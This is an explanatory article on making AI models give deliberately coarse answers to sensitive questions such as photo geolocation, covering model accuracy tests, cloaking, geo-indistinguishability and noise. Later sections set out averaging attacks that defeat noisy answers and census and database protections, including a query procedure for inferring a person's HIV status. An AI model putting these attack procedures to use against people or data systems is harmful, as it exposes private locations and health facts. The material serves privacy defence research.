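# Training AI models to give deliberately coarse answers to sensitive questions

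## What it means to coarsen an inference

Vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text, can often work out where a photograph was taken. Road markings, roofs, trees and shop signs may be enough, even without a location tag or a famous building. Most people are unaware of this, according to Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026), which lists covert surveillance, doxxing (exposing someone by publishing their private details), discriminatory policing and profiling among the risks. One possible safeguard is coarsening, in which a developer trains or instructs a model to give a less precise answer than it could, such as the city instead of the street, or an age range instead of a writer's exact age. An answer's granularity is its level of detail, which for a location ranges from country down to coordinates. Whether coarsening works depends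 on the asker, the person or program that questions the model and may try to recover the precise value.

A user uploads a photo of an ordinary residential street in Braga, a city in northern Portugal, and asks where it is. The model correctly identifies the street. It could then reply with exact coordinates, reply "a city in northern Portugal", decline to answer, or give a wrong address a few streets away.

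Of the four replies, only "a city in northern Portugal" is coarsening. It is less specific than the coordinates, but it is true and won't mislead anyone who relies on it. The refusal gives no location. The wrong address looks more helpful than any reply except the coordinates, but it creates a false belief and may send someone looking for the house to a stranger's door.

Blurring is not always this easy to distinguish from misleading. *Location Privacy in Conservation* (Imanda and Wright, 2019) proposes that biologists publish randomly displaced coordinates for endangered animals, using a method called geo-indistinguishability that makes it hard to tell which of several nearby positions is the true one. A displaced coordinate is strictly false, but it doesn't deceive readers who know that the biologists moved the point and roughly how far. The nearby address in Braga is misleading because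 the model presents it as the real one.

A developer would want a coarse reply rather than a refusal mostly because many people who ask have decent reasons. A journalist verifying a video, for example, may need to know whether it really comes from the country its uploader named, but not which street it shows. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, object to blanket restrictions for this reason, and they measured what is lost through caution. They collected 1,200 real photos, and human annotators decided for each whether a model should abstain, name a country or city, or give the exact place. A reply more precise than the annotators' choice counts as over-disclosure, and a less precise one counts as under-disclosure.

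When asked plainly for the location, GPT-5 over-disclosed on 47.6% of the photos and under-disclosed on 7.1%. Claude Sonnet 4, which like GPT-5 dates from 2025, refused most sensitive requests; it over-disclosed on 11.5% and under-disclosed on 39.2%. It also placed only 13.5% of photos within 200 km, compared with 48.6% for GPT-5, though this gap is partly due to the scoring, because Yang and colleagues count a refusal as the largest possible error. Refusing protected privacy but made the model much less useful, and a city-level answer might have recovered some of that usefulness.

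Yang and colleagues criticize a fixed limit on granularity. A photo of the Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas calls for the exact place, and "a city in Nevada" would be needlessly vague. For a photo of a political protest, their annotators wanted no location given. Coarsening suits the cases in between, and identifying those cases takes a separate judgement.

### How precisely models can locate a photo

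A model might also answer "a city in northern Portugal" because that is all it could work out. In that case it has not coarsened anything, and no prompt could extract a street from it. The safeguard matters only when the model can infer something more precise.

The largest recent test is reported in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, published in September 2026. Anthropic asked its own Claude models and Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain), to guess where 6,000 photos from the image-sharing site Flickr were taken, without search, metadata or tools. It had no human results on the same photos, so it used players of GeoGuessr, an online game of locating Street View scenes, as a stand-in.

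| Model or group of players | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01%) | 151 km | not reported |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | not reported |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | not reported |

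Anthropic concluded that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos. The comparison with human players is loose. The players' figures come from 458 matches that Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) used in *PIGEON* to test their own geolocation system. Players saw Street View rather than holiday photos, and they could pan and move around the scene, which gave them more information than a single still image. But Haas and colleagues note that the game gets harder with every round, which increases the players' errors. It is hard to say whether these differences make the players look better or worse overall.

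*GeoAgent* (2026) tested people and models on the same street-view task and found a median error of 995.9 km for its human reference and 5 km for the best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. The human reference is clearly below the level of a GeoGuessr champion, but it may be the better comparison for privacy, because a stranger who wonders where a photo was taken usually isn't an expert either.

For coarsening, the share of photos located within 1 km matters more than the median error. Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 have nearly the same median error, but Kimi K3 locates about 1.7 times as many photos within 1 km, so a coarsening rule would need to hold back more of its street-level answers. Even Mythos Preview locates fewer than a quarter of the photos that closely. For most photos in this test, a district-level or city-level answer would therefore have revealed about as much as the model could infer.

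Flickr photos have been online for years, so models may remember some of them. Anthropic saw a similar spread of results on images newer than the models' training data. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, tested models for the investigative outlet Bellingcat on 52 photos that had never appeared on the internet. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 within a kilometre of where they were taken, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. Claude Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, but none came close to finding the exact spot reliably.

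Models also seldom held back in the test when asked for coordinates, and Postma and Ramalho record a handful of non-answers. The commercial service GeoSeer turned down four photos as unsuitable, and Mistral Large 4 turned down one for lack of information. Neither message mentions privacy.

A newer result, from November, is more striking but much less reliable, because it comes from a single run on ten photos. For 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet known in English as The Paper collected ten photos from colleagues' phones, taken in ten countries, and removed the coordinates. The free version of ChatGPT, running on GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 km and placed six of the ten within a kilometre. ChatGPT could search the web, and for a seaside photo from Chile it found a government decree on maritime concessions that mentioned a pier like the one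 in the picture. People with ordinary accounts have this kind of search too, so the result is closer to real use than a test without tools.

The fact-checkers had also ranked the photos by how hard they looked to locate. The only photo that all six systems placed within a kilometre was one from Spain, which the fact-checkers had rated 5 out of 10 for difficulty. The photo they thought easiest, of a Los Angeles street with a clear bus-stop sign, came seventh because Gemini placed it in Japan. A person deciding whether a picture is safe to post may be no better than the fact-checkers at guessing how easily an AI system could locate it.

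### An ability and a rule about what to say

These tests measured how well a model can locate a photo, not whether it should give the location. "Name the city and stop" is a rule about what to say, and a model can have the ability to locate photos with or without that rule.

There is some evidence that models can also judge the appropriate level of detail better than their replies show. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick the right level from a list, with guidelines, and it agreed with the annotators on 64.7% of photos, compared with 45.3% when it answered in its own words. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the hidden states of four smaller models, which are the numbers a model computes internally before it produces words. A linear formula fitted to those numbers picked the appropriate level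 in 54% to 59% of cases, while the models' replies matched it in 28% to 47%. Picking at random among the three levels would be right about a third of the time.

Chen and colleagues fitted their formula to human labels, so they found information that someone could use to build a rule. This does not mean that the models already had a rule and ignored it. The finding still makes coarsening look feasible, because a developer may not have to teach a model from scratch which photos are sensitive. However, training a model to say less does not necessarily remove its ability to give precise answers, and further training may bring those answers back.

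### Inferences from text, and about animals

Location is the best-measured case, but the same separation applies wherever a model can infer more than it should report. People's writing contains clues to their age, health and income, which a model could report coarsely, for example as an age band, a class of illness or an income bracket. Images can also reveal social facts. Haas and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred local income, race, education and voting patterns from Street View pictures.

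Models can infer location from text as well. Anthropic gave models a search tool and a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users, and had them estimate where each user lived. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the users within a kilometre. Most of these had mentioned a dormitory, a venue or a street, and Anthropic attributed another 23 to luck. The other 17 had revealed their location only through clues such as dialect, slang, transit lines and local sports teams, so a filter that deletes place names from posts would do little to protect them.

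An animal's location can be sensitive too. Imanda and Wright recount that after scientists described the gecko *Goniurosaurus luii* in 1999, it became a prized rarity in the pet trade, selling for $1,500 to $2,000 an animal, and by the early 2000s collectors had wiped out the local population. Biologists who described two related species in 2015 openly withheld the collecting sites but offered them to fellow scientists on request. In terms of the Braga photo, this is a refusal with an exception for fellow scientists, whereas publishing a map that showed only the province would have been coarsening.

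### What the asker believes before and after

How much a reply reveals depends on what the asker already thought. Statisticians call the belief before a piece of evidence the prior and the belief after it the posterior. Georgia Tech describes how Radu Casapu, a planning student, works out where a photo of a road was taken. A red hipped roof and white walls suggest Spain or Portugal. Trees that look like eucalyptus point to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. Flat, wide signposts are common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly settles on Galicia. The posterior from each clue serves as the prior for the next.

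Anthropic's Twitter test measures such a shift. Many of the users lived in New York, so always guessing New York City, without reading any posts, gave a median error of 727 km. That guess reduces the prior to a single point. After reading the posts, the best model had a median error of 20.1 km. For a separate set of 185 users, Anthropic gave the models only a pseudonym. No model beat the New York guess, because the pseudonyms carried no information that could shift the belief.

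Models, like people, benefit from a good prior. When *GeoContext* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a reference point near the true location along with the photo, the model's answer was within a kilometre in 52.6% of cases. Some of this accuracy comes from the setup, because the nearest reference points were only 0.5 to 1.5 km away and repeating one would often be close enough.

In the Braga example, an asker who has looked at the photo might give Porto a 50% chance, Lisbon 40% and Braga 10%. The reply "a city in northern Portugal" rules out Lisbon, which raises Porto to 83% and Braga to 17%. The asker is now much surer of Porto, but Porto is still five times as likely as Braga because the reply adds only the information its words imply.

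Suppose instead that the model names Porto outright whenever a photo shows Porto, since the city is large and famous, and coarsens only for smaller places. An asker who has noticed this habit can now rule out Porto as well. Braga goes from 10% to certainty, on the strength of the very same words. This is what leaking precision means: the reply narrows the asker's belief beyond the granularity it states. The rule of probability behind the example (Bayes' rule) is short. For any two places A and B,

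odds of A over B after the reply = odds before the reply × P(reply if A) ÷ P(reply if B).

A coarse reply leaks nothing about where in its region a photo was taken if the model is equally likely to give that reply for every place in the region, because the last two terms then cancel. In the leaking case, P(reply if Porto) is zero. A single reply isn't enough to tell whether it leaks, because that depends on what the model would have said about other photos. Even a reply that doesn't leak can reveal the city to someone who has already narrowed down the possibilities. For example, an asker who knows that the photographer has only ever been to Braga and Lisbon can infer Braga from "northern Portugal".

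### Three kinds of asker

Who is asking therefore matters as much as how the model answers. The mildest case is someone who asks once and has little other information. Against this person, a coarse answer may be enough protection by itself.

A persistent asker puts many questions to the model, rephrases them, crops the photo, and combines the replies with auxiliary data. Auxiliary data is information from elsewhere that is correlated with the hidden value, such as a friend list, a gym's opening hours, or other photos from the same account. The asker may be a program and can keep asking for a long time.

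An asker who has the model's weights, or parameters, can read its hidden states directly or retrain it, and so does not depend on its replies. Chen and colleagues leave this case out of their threat model, in which the adversary submits an image and a question and sees only the model's reply.

Yang and colleagues instead divide users by skill and intent, into everyday users, experts who refine a request over several turns in good faith, and experts who set out to manipulate the model. For coarsening, it is more useful to divide users by access, because a well-meaning user who keeps asking follow-up questions can collect the same replies as a stalker. Users don't need special status to get the weights of a capable model either. Kimi K3 is free to download, and it located about one in six of Anthropic's photos to within a kilometre.

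## Blurring by region and blurring by noise

A model trained to withhold a precise location can instead name a region that contains it, such as "a city in northern Portugal", or give a point near it, as with the displaced coordinates that Imanda and Wright proposed for endangered animals. Computer scientists developed both methods long before AI models could locate photos, for phone users who wanted to find a nearby restaurant without telling the service provider exactly where they were. In that setting, the provider asks for the location, and the exact position comes from a satellite receiver rather than an inference. The same mathematics applies to AI models because in both cases someone sees a blurred report and tries to work out the precise value.

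### Hiding among k people

Gruteser and Grunwald (2003), in *Anonymous Usage of Location-Based Services Through Spatial and Temporal Cloaking*, proposed spatial cloaking, which replaces an exact position with a region that contains it. Their example is a driver who sends a request from their own driveway. Even if the request carries no name, anyone can match the coordinates to an address and the address to an owner. They proposed making the region large enough to hold at least k people, so that the sender is k-anonymous, meaning that the reported position fits at least k − 1 other people equally well.

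The scheme needs a trusted server between the drivers and the provider. Every vehicle regularly sends the server its exact position. When a driver makes a request, the server strips out the name and network address and computes a region:

1. Start with the whole square that the server covers.
2. Divide the current square into four equal quarters and take the one that contains the driver.
3. Count the vehicles in that quarter. If it holds at least k, make it the current square and go back to step 2.
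4. If it holds fewer than k, stop and report the current square.

Suppose k is 5 and the server covers a square 2 km across with 60 vehicles in it. The driver's quarter, 1 km across, holds 21 vehicles. The next one, 500 m across, holds 8, and the one after that holds only 3, so the server reports the 500 m square. A provider with no other information has a one-in-eight chance of picking the right driver.

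Gruteser and Grunwald simulated traffic in four parts of Denver, using road maps and traffic counts, with k set to 5. The median resolution was 30 m and 65 m in the two areas with mostly expressways, and 125 m and 250 m in the two with mostly smaller streets. The squares held about ten vehicles on average, twice the required number, because each step changes the area by a factor of four. Where a square was too large to be useful, the server could instead wait until k vehicles had passed through a smaller one, which blurs the time rather than the place.

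These results were good for the paper's purpose, since US regulators at the time wanted emergency calls from mobile phones located to within about 125 m. The expressway figures are less encouraging for coarsening, because a 30 m square may hide which of ten drivers sent a request but still reveals where all ten are.

### Why k does not limit what the asker learns

Shokri, Troncoso and colleagues (2010), in *Unraveling an Old Cloak*, trace the trouble to confusing two secrets: who sent a request and where a particular person is. If all k people in a region are in the same bar, the provider can't tell which of them sent the request but knows they are all in the bar. If they are all in a clinic, the region reveals that sensitive fact about each of them, however large k is. Similarly, a record in a medical database that fits k patients equally well protects none of them if all k have cancer.

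The asker often knows who posted a photo and wants to know where that person was. Hiding the person among k others then protects an identity the asker already knows. A model also can't count people as the server did, because it doesn't know who else was near the camera. It could use the number of residents instead, but a district with 10,000 residents may have only one clinic, so naming the district could reveal the exact location of a photo taken at a clinic.

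Bamba, Liu and colleagues partly fixed this with PrivacyGrid, a cloaking system that lets users set a minimum number of different places in the region as well as a minimum number of people. They call the requirement for different places location l-diversity. It would rule out a region that consists of a single clinic, but the choice of region can still reveal something about the user.

Shokri and colleagues imagine a street late in the evening, when the asker can assume that anyone using the service is at home. The server always reports the smallest region with four active users. When a resident of house A makes a request, the server reports a region covering houses A, B, E and F, although one covering A, B, C and D would have been smaller. The asker can infer that the residents of C and D are out or not using the service, and that the other four are all at home. Gruteser and Grunwald noticed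 a related failure in their own algorithm. If the server reports a different quarter of a square for each of three drivers, but the whole square for a fourth, the fourth driver must be in the remaining quarter, because the server would have reported any of the other quarters on its own.

A model that named the district in busy parts of Braga and only said "Braga" in quiet ones would leak in the same way as the model that named Porto outright. A developer can prevent this by drawing up the regions in advance, with one reply for each. Shokri and colleagues also favour regions computed in advance, because tracking everyone's live position adds no protection against an asker who has only general knowledge of people's habits.

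### A limit on how far a report can shift the odds

*Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) adapts differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a database. Differential privacy requires that changing one person's record barely change the probability of any published result. Applied directly to one person's location, this would be too strict, because a report from Paris would have to look almost the same as a report from London, and no restaurant finder could use it. The paper therefore weakens the requirement as the distance between two locations grows.

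Their definition concerns a mechanism, which is a random rule for choosing what to report. A mechanism satisfies geo-indistinguishability if, for any two true positions x and x′ and any report z,

P(z if x) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) × P(z if x′),

where d(x, x′) is the straight-line distance between the two positions. The number ε is the privacy parameter, and a smaller ε means more blur. It has a unit, "per metre" or "per kilometre", so an ε of 0.1 per metre is the same as 100 per kilometre. What matters is the product of ε and the distance. If that product is ln 2, no report is more than twice as likely from one position as from the other. If it is ln 4, the limit is four times.

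The rule for updating odds, given earlier, uses this same ratio, P(reply if A) ÷ P(reply if B), so geo-indistinguishability caps how far one report can shift the asker's odds between two places. Suppose an asker thinks one house is nine times as likely as another, and ε times the distance between them is ln 4. The report can then change those odds by at most a factor of four in either direction, leaving the first house between 2.25 and 36 times as likely in the asker's view. The cap would still be four if the asker had started at even odds or at a thousand to one. The guarantee is therefore independent of the asker's prior, which is useful because a developer seldom knows what an asker already believes.

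The asker can still find the place in some cases, even with this guarantee. Andrés and colleagues give the example of an asker who knows that someone is at an airport, but not which one. Any report precise enough to be useful reveals the city, and the city reveals the airport. The guarantee still holds, but airports in different cities are so far apart that it allows a report to change the odds between them enormously.

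In practice, people set ε by choosing a radius r and the largest privacy loss ℓ they will accept within it, then dividing ℓ by r. *Channel Chart Location Privacy Based on Geo-Indistinguishability* (2026) still uses these two quantities.

### Planar Laplace noise

To meet the definition, Andrés and colleagues move the true position by a random displacement called planar Laplace noise. The probability density of the reported point falls off exponentially with its distance r from the true position, in proportion to e^(−εr). The points at distance r form a circle of circumference 2πr, so the total over the whole plane is the integral of 2πr·e^(−εr), which is 2π/ε². Probabilities must add up to one, and dividing by this total gives the density

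(ε²/2π) e^(−εr).

For a report z and two possible positions x and x′, the ratio of z's density given x to its density given x′ is e^(ε·(d(x′, z) − d(x, z))). By the triangle inequality, the two distances differ by at most d(x, x′), so the ratio is at most e^(ε·d(x, x′)), as the definition requires.

The density is highest at the true position itself, yet very small displacements are unlikely, because there is little area close to a point. Multiplying the density by 2πr gives the distribution of the distance alone, ε²r·e^(−εr), which peaks at 1/ε. Adding it up from zero gives the probability that the displacement is at most r:

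1 − (1 + εr) e^(−εr).

To generate a report, a program picks a random direction and a random number between 0 and 1, then moves the point in that direction by the distance at which this formula equals that number. The mean displacement is 2/ε.

Andrés and colleagues use an ε of ln 4 per 200 m, or about 0.0069 per metre, which gives a mean displacement of about 290 m. Half of all reports fall within about 240 m of the true position, 95% within about 680 m and 99.2% within 1 km.

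*Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?* (Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González, 2017) translates ε into the chance that the asker makes a mistake. If an asker thinks two positions a distance d apart are equally likely, and picks the better candidate after seeing a report, the probability of a wrong choice is at least 1/(1 + e^(εd)), whatever the report. For an ε of ln 4 per 200 m, the minimum error probabilities are as follows.

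| Distance between the two positions | Largest shift in the odds | Asker's minimum chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.4 times | 41% |
| 100 m | 2 times | 33% |
| 200 m | 4 times | 20% |
| 400 m | 16 times | 6% |
| 1 km | 1,024 times | 0.1% |

Oya and colleagues think that users of the method often accept weak protection without noticing. If the asker is to guess wrong at least 40% of the time when choosing between any two positions 200 m apart, the noise must move the point by 1 km on average, and by more than 2.3 km in one report out of twenty. Database researchers can sometimes achieve a privacy loss as low as 0.01 with little noise, because one person hardly changes a total. But a location report is about only one person, and achieving the same privacy loss over 100 m would require moving the point by 20 km on average.

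They also compared planar Laplace noise with two simpler kinds, Gaussian noise (a bell curve) and noise spread uniformly over a disc. For the same average displacement, both left the asker with a larger average error at every useful level of protection. Planar Laplace noise is better only in the worst case, where the other two guarantee no minimum protection. The choice depends on whether one cares more about protecting the typical person or the unluckiest one.

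For photo geolocation, an ε of ln 4 per 200 m adds too little noise to give much protection. If the model identified the exact spot, nearly every location it reported with this noise would still be within 1 km, which the tests of AI models count as a close hit. Blurring on the scale of a city needs a much smaller ε. A mean displacement of 10 km corresponds to an ε of 0.2 per kilometre, and a reported location can then shift the odds between two streets 1 km apart by at most 22%.

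### Rounding and cutting off

A program can't report points with unlimited decimals on an infinite plane, so it has to round the noisy point to a grid and keep it within some area. Takagi, Cao and colleagues (2020) prove in *Geo-Graph-Indistinguishability* that any processing of the noisy point preserves the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the true position again. A program could even report only the name of the district the noisy point falls in. The guarantee needs a small correction because the noisy point has limited precision even before the program rounds it. Andrés and colleagues compensate by using a slightly smaller ε, which adds negligible noise with standard double-precision numbers.

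If a noisy point falls outside the permitted area, for example outside the country, the program moves it to the nearest permitted grid point. This is safe because the area is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the true position.

Oya and colleagues warn that promising a maximum error, such as 500 m, destroys the guarantee of geo-indistinguishability. Suppose a report lands 450 m from one house and 550 m from another. An asker who knows about the limit can rule out the second house completely, even though the two houses may be only 100 m apart. Geo-indistinguishability therefore comes with a small chance of a very inaccurate report.

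Noise can also put a reported location somewhere implausible, such as in the sea. Takagi and colleagues found that, on an artificial map with one road, an asker who knew where the road was inferred the true position more accurately than one who didn't. Moving each noisy point onto the road increased the informed asker's error for the same average loss of accuracy.

### Fitting the noise to known habits

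Planar Laplace noise is equally likely to move a point in any direction, towards a shopping street or an empty field. Someone who knows where people tend to be can design a more useful mechanism. In 2012, a group led by Reza Shokri showed how to compute one that maximizes the asker's expected error for a given average displacement. That mechanism is optimal against an asker with one particular prior, and may do much worse against askers with other priors.

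Bordenabe, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2014), in *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy*, fix ε and look for the mechanism with the smallest average displacement. For a list of n places, the unknowns are n² probabilities, one for each pair of true place and reported place. The average displacement is a sum of these unknowns with weights that depend on the prior, and each requirement of geo-indistinguishability is a linear inequality, so standard linear programming finds the best solution. The prior affects only how useful the reports are, and the guarantee holds for every asker.

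The drawback is the amount of computation required, because the number of inequalities grows with n³ and is already about 125,000 for 50 places. Bordenabe and colleagues reduced this growth to n² by imposing the inequalities only between selected pairs of places, with a small loss of accuracy.

The evaluation used GPS traces from 86 people in Beijing and the 50 busiest cells of a grid, each roughly 700 m across. The mechanisms were built from people's habits over the whole day. Against an asker who knew only those habits, the proposed mechanism tied with Shokri's. When the asker also knew whether it was morning, afternoon or night, the proposed mechanism generally left the asker with a larger error than either Shokri's or planar Laplace noise at equal average displacement. This small advantage was enough to undo the benefit of optimizing for a single prior.

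Kawamoto and Murakami (2018), in *On the Anonymization of Differentially Private Location Obfuscation*, applied both kinds of noise to the positions of 14,951 people in Manhattan. Planar Laplace noise spread the reported positions over the whole map, while the optimized mechanism had the side effect of pulling them towards crowded areas. This keeps the average displacement low because most people are in crowded areas. A photo service that used the optimized mechanism would tend to report a famous square for photos taken in the quiet streets around it.

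The same experiment shows that noise and spatial cloaking protect different things. Unless the noise was heavy, at least one person's reported grid cell was unique. Geo-indistinguishability obscures a person's location but does not guarantee that their identity stays hidden.

### A dense city and an empty valley

A fixed ε produces the same noise everywhere. Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati (2015), in *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy*, object that distance is a poor measure of what people want to hide. A 300 m radius covers many homes, shops and offices in a large city, but perhaps only one house in the countryside. Even in a city, 300 m may not be enough to hide that someone is at a large hospital complex.

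If two farmhouses are 2 km apart in an otherwise empty valley and ε is ln 4 per 200 m, a report can shift the odds between them by a factor of 4¹⁰, or more than a million, so it will usually reveal which farmhouse it is. To reduce that factor to four, the developer would have to make ε ten times smaller. This would raise the mean displacement from 290 m to 2.9 km, in the middle of Porto as well as in the valley.

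Chatzikokolakis and colleagues solve this by replacing the straight-line distance in the definition with an elastic one. They divide greater Paris into cells of 100 m and score each cell for how much cover it offers. A cell gets a small score for its area and more for buildings and amenities recorded in OpenStreetMap, a public map database. An algorithm then sets the distances so that every cell has enough cover among the cells that are hard to tell apart from it. Two cells are hard to tell apart if a report can shift the odds between them by at most a factor of two. On average, a circle with a radius of 300 m provides enough cover in the city, while empty land needs a radius of 3 km. The noise ranges from a few hundred metres in dense areas to several kilometres in sparse ones.

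They compared the elastic method with planar Laplace noise on public check-ins from two social networks, setting both to the same average displacement in central Paris. There, the two methods protected people about equally well against an asker who tried to guess the exact venue. In the suburb of Nanterre, planar Laplace noise protected people less well, and the asker's chance of error fell as low as 62%, while the elastic method kept it higher. In central Paris, the elastic method did slightly worse against an asker who would settle for a nearby guess, with a median error of 1,056 m on one of the networks, compared with 1,180 m for planar Laplace noise. The Nanterre results rest on only about 400 check-ins per network, and there were too few check-ins farther out to test the methods in the countryside.

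Spatial cloaking adjusts to population density without any extra mechanism, because the server keeps the region large enough to hold at least k people. Place names, which a model would most naturally use, don't adjust reliably. A rule to name only the town hides a photographer among hundreds of thousands of people in a city, but in a village it may narrow the location to three houses.

### Choosing between a region and noise

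A model can honestly answer with a region that contains the true place, but if it gives a noisy point, like the biologists' displaced coordinates, it needs to say that the point has been displaced. With an ε of ln 4 per 200 m, the model could say "within about 680 m of this point" and be right 95% of the time. Stating this radius doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, which already assumes that the asker knows how the mechanism works.

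Phone users can also correct for the noise. In Andrés and colleagues' design, the phone asks for restaurants within about 1 km of the noisy point, then discards those too far from the user's real position. Someone who asks a model where a photo was taken doesn't know the true location and can't make this correction, so a false answer does more harm.

If the regions are fixed in advance, the same photo always gets the same reply. Adding fresh noise to each request produces a different point each time, and the privacy guarantee weakens with each additional reply.

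Andrés and colleagues compared the two methods on a small map, 900 m across and divided into nine zones. The cloaking method reported the centre of the zone, and they set the planar Laplace noise to the same average displacement, about 107 m. When the asker considered all positions equally likely, the methods protected equally well. For three uneven priors, the asker's error was larger with noise. Andrés and colleagues chose the map and the priors themselves, so this is modest evidence in favour of noise.

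The guarantees differ most at a region's border. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues show how to express a fixed region in terms of geo-indistinguishability, by setting the distance between any two points inside it to zero and the distance from a point inside to a point outside to infinity. A report then doesn't change the odds between points within the region, whatever the asker's prior, but there is no protection across the border. If an asker has narrowed the search to two houses 50 m apart on opposite sides of a district boundary, the name of the district reveals which house it is. With noise at ln 4 per 200 m, the same asker would still be wrong at least 41% of the time.

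## What repeated questions recover

That 41% applies to a single report. If each answer gets fresh noise, someone who asks about the same photo a hundred times gets a hundred points scattered around the true position, and their average is a much better guess than any one of them. This averaging attack needs no information besides the answers, and a short program can run it overnight.

### How fast the noise cancels

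Each answer is the true position plus a random displacement, so the mean of n answers misses the true position by the mean of the n displacements. The expected square of this error measures its typical size. Squaring the sum of the displacements gives the square of each one plus a cross term for every pair. The cross terms average to zero because the displacements are independent and planar Laplace noise is equally likely to point in any direction. The n squares have the same expected value, and their sum is divided by n², so the expected squared error of the mean is that of one answer divided by n.

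For one answer, the distance r has the density ε²r·e^(−εr) given earlier. The expected value of r² is the integral of ε²r³·e^(−εr), which is ε² × 6/ε⁴, or 6/ε². The root-mean-square error of the mean of n answers is therefore

√6 / (ε√n).

| Number of answers | Error with ε = ln 4 per 200 m | Error with ε = 0.2 per km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 m | 12.2 km |
| 10 | 112 m | 3.9 km |
| 100 | 35 m | 1.2 km |
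| 1,000 | 11 m | 390 m |
| 10,000 | 3.5 m | 122 m |

The second column of errors is for noise on the scale of a city. Noise this large raises the number of questions an asker needs, but a program can easily ask ten thousand. The asker can also improve on the mean. With planar Laplace noise, the most likely true position is the point with the smallest total distance to all the answers, and for large n its error is 2/(ε√n), about 18% less than that of the mean.

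The privacy guarantee weakens too. The answers are independent, so the probability of a whole set is the product of the separate probabilities. Each answer can shift the odds between two places by at most a factor of e^(εd), so n answers can shift them by at most e^(nεd). Andrés and colleagues state this as a composition rule, under which n independent answers at ε together guarantee only nε. For the two houses 50 m apart, the asker's minimum chance of error falls from 41% after one answer to 3% after ten and 0.1% after twenty.

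This guarantee describes the worst case, and a typical asker learns less. The mean of a hundred answers at ε is off by 35 m, whereas a single answer at 100ε would be off by 3.5 m.

A developer could plan for a hundred questions by giving each answer a hundredth of ε. This would keep the total at ε but increase the mean displacement of each answer from 290 m to 29 km. Even a user who averaged all hundred answers would be 3.5 km off, ten times worse than with one answer at the original ε. Drawing the noise once and giving everyone the same answer would sacrifice far less accuracy.

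### Storing the noise

The standard way to prevent people from averaging out the noise is to draw it once and store it, so that every repeated request returns the same displaced point. But it is hard to recognize when two questions are the same. Two systems for publishing statistics used stored noise, and researchers defeated both by asking the same question in different forms.

One was TableBuilder, an online tool from the Australian Bureau of Statistics that lets people count census records, such as the 25-year-olds in a suburb. It added a small random number, within fixed limits, to each count and hid very low counts. If two questions selected exactly the same people, they got the same random number, so rewording a question achieved nothing. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, got round this by asking about different groups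 of people that add up to the same total:

1. Take several suburbs and split them into two groups.
2. Ask for the count in each group and add the two answers. The sum is the true total plus two random numbers.
3. Split the same suburbs differently and repeat. The groups now contain different people, so the noise is fresh, but the true total hasn't changed.
4. Average the sums.

Four suburbs can be split into two groups in 7 ways, and twelve suburbs in 2,047. To find the count for one suburb, the attacker runs the procedure once with that suburb and once without it, then subtracts the second result from the first. This works even when the tool hides the suburb's count because it is too low. Such counts are sensitive because a count of one may identify a person.

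For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar attacked synthetic data instead of the real census, using an interface to the same algorithm with noise of at most 2 in either direction. With 200 splits (400 questions) for each count, they recovered all 107 counts of one attribute exactly, including six the tool had suppressed. With 50 splits, they recovered 104. Larger noise only slowed the attack. On an extract from the US census, with noise of up to 5, 250 splits recovered about 93% of the counts by age.

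Keeping the size of the noise secret would not have helped either, since a few hundred questions were usually enough to work it out. Asghar and Kaafar show that the noise must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of questions, which matches the √n in the averaging formula, so any fixed limit on the noise eventually fails. The bureau acknowledged the problem and planned changes, including a cap on each user's questions.

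The other system was Diffix, a commercial product that also stood between analysts and a database. Its designers called its noise "sticky". As *Diffix-Birch* (2018) explains, part of the noise depended only on the conditions in the question, such as "age = 37", and stayed the same wherever a condition appeared, to stop analysts from averaging it away. Another part also depended on which people matched the question, to stop analysts from isolating one person by subtracting two almost identical counts.

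Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, exploited the second part of the noise. Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old in his postal area and wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many people in the area don't have HIV, then how many of those people aren't 37. If Bob has HIV, both questions select the same people, and most of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If he doesn't, the groups differ by one person, and the noise that depends on the group no longer cancels.

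One subtraction isn't conclusive, so the attacker repeats it with dummy conditions that exclude nobody, such as "age is not 15" in a database of adults. Each dummy condition produces new noise. If the difference between the two counts hardly changes across repetitions, Bob has HIV. If it varies widely, he doesn't.

On four datasets, this attack correctly inferred the secret for 87% to 97% of all records tested, with a median of 304 questions per person. A version that needed at most 32 questions covered 55.4% of the people and was right about 91.7% of those. Diffix's designers had responded to an earlier form of the attack by saying that its assumptions rarely held in practice. The later version, with dummy conditions, checks its assumptions as it runs. Dummy conditions are hard to filter out safely, because a system that always dropped "age is not 15" would reveal that the database contains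 only adults.

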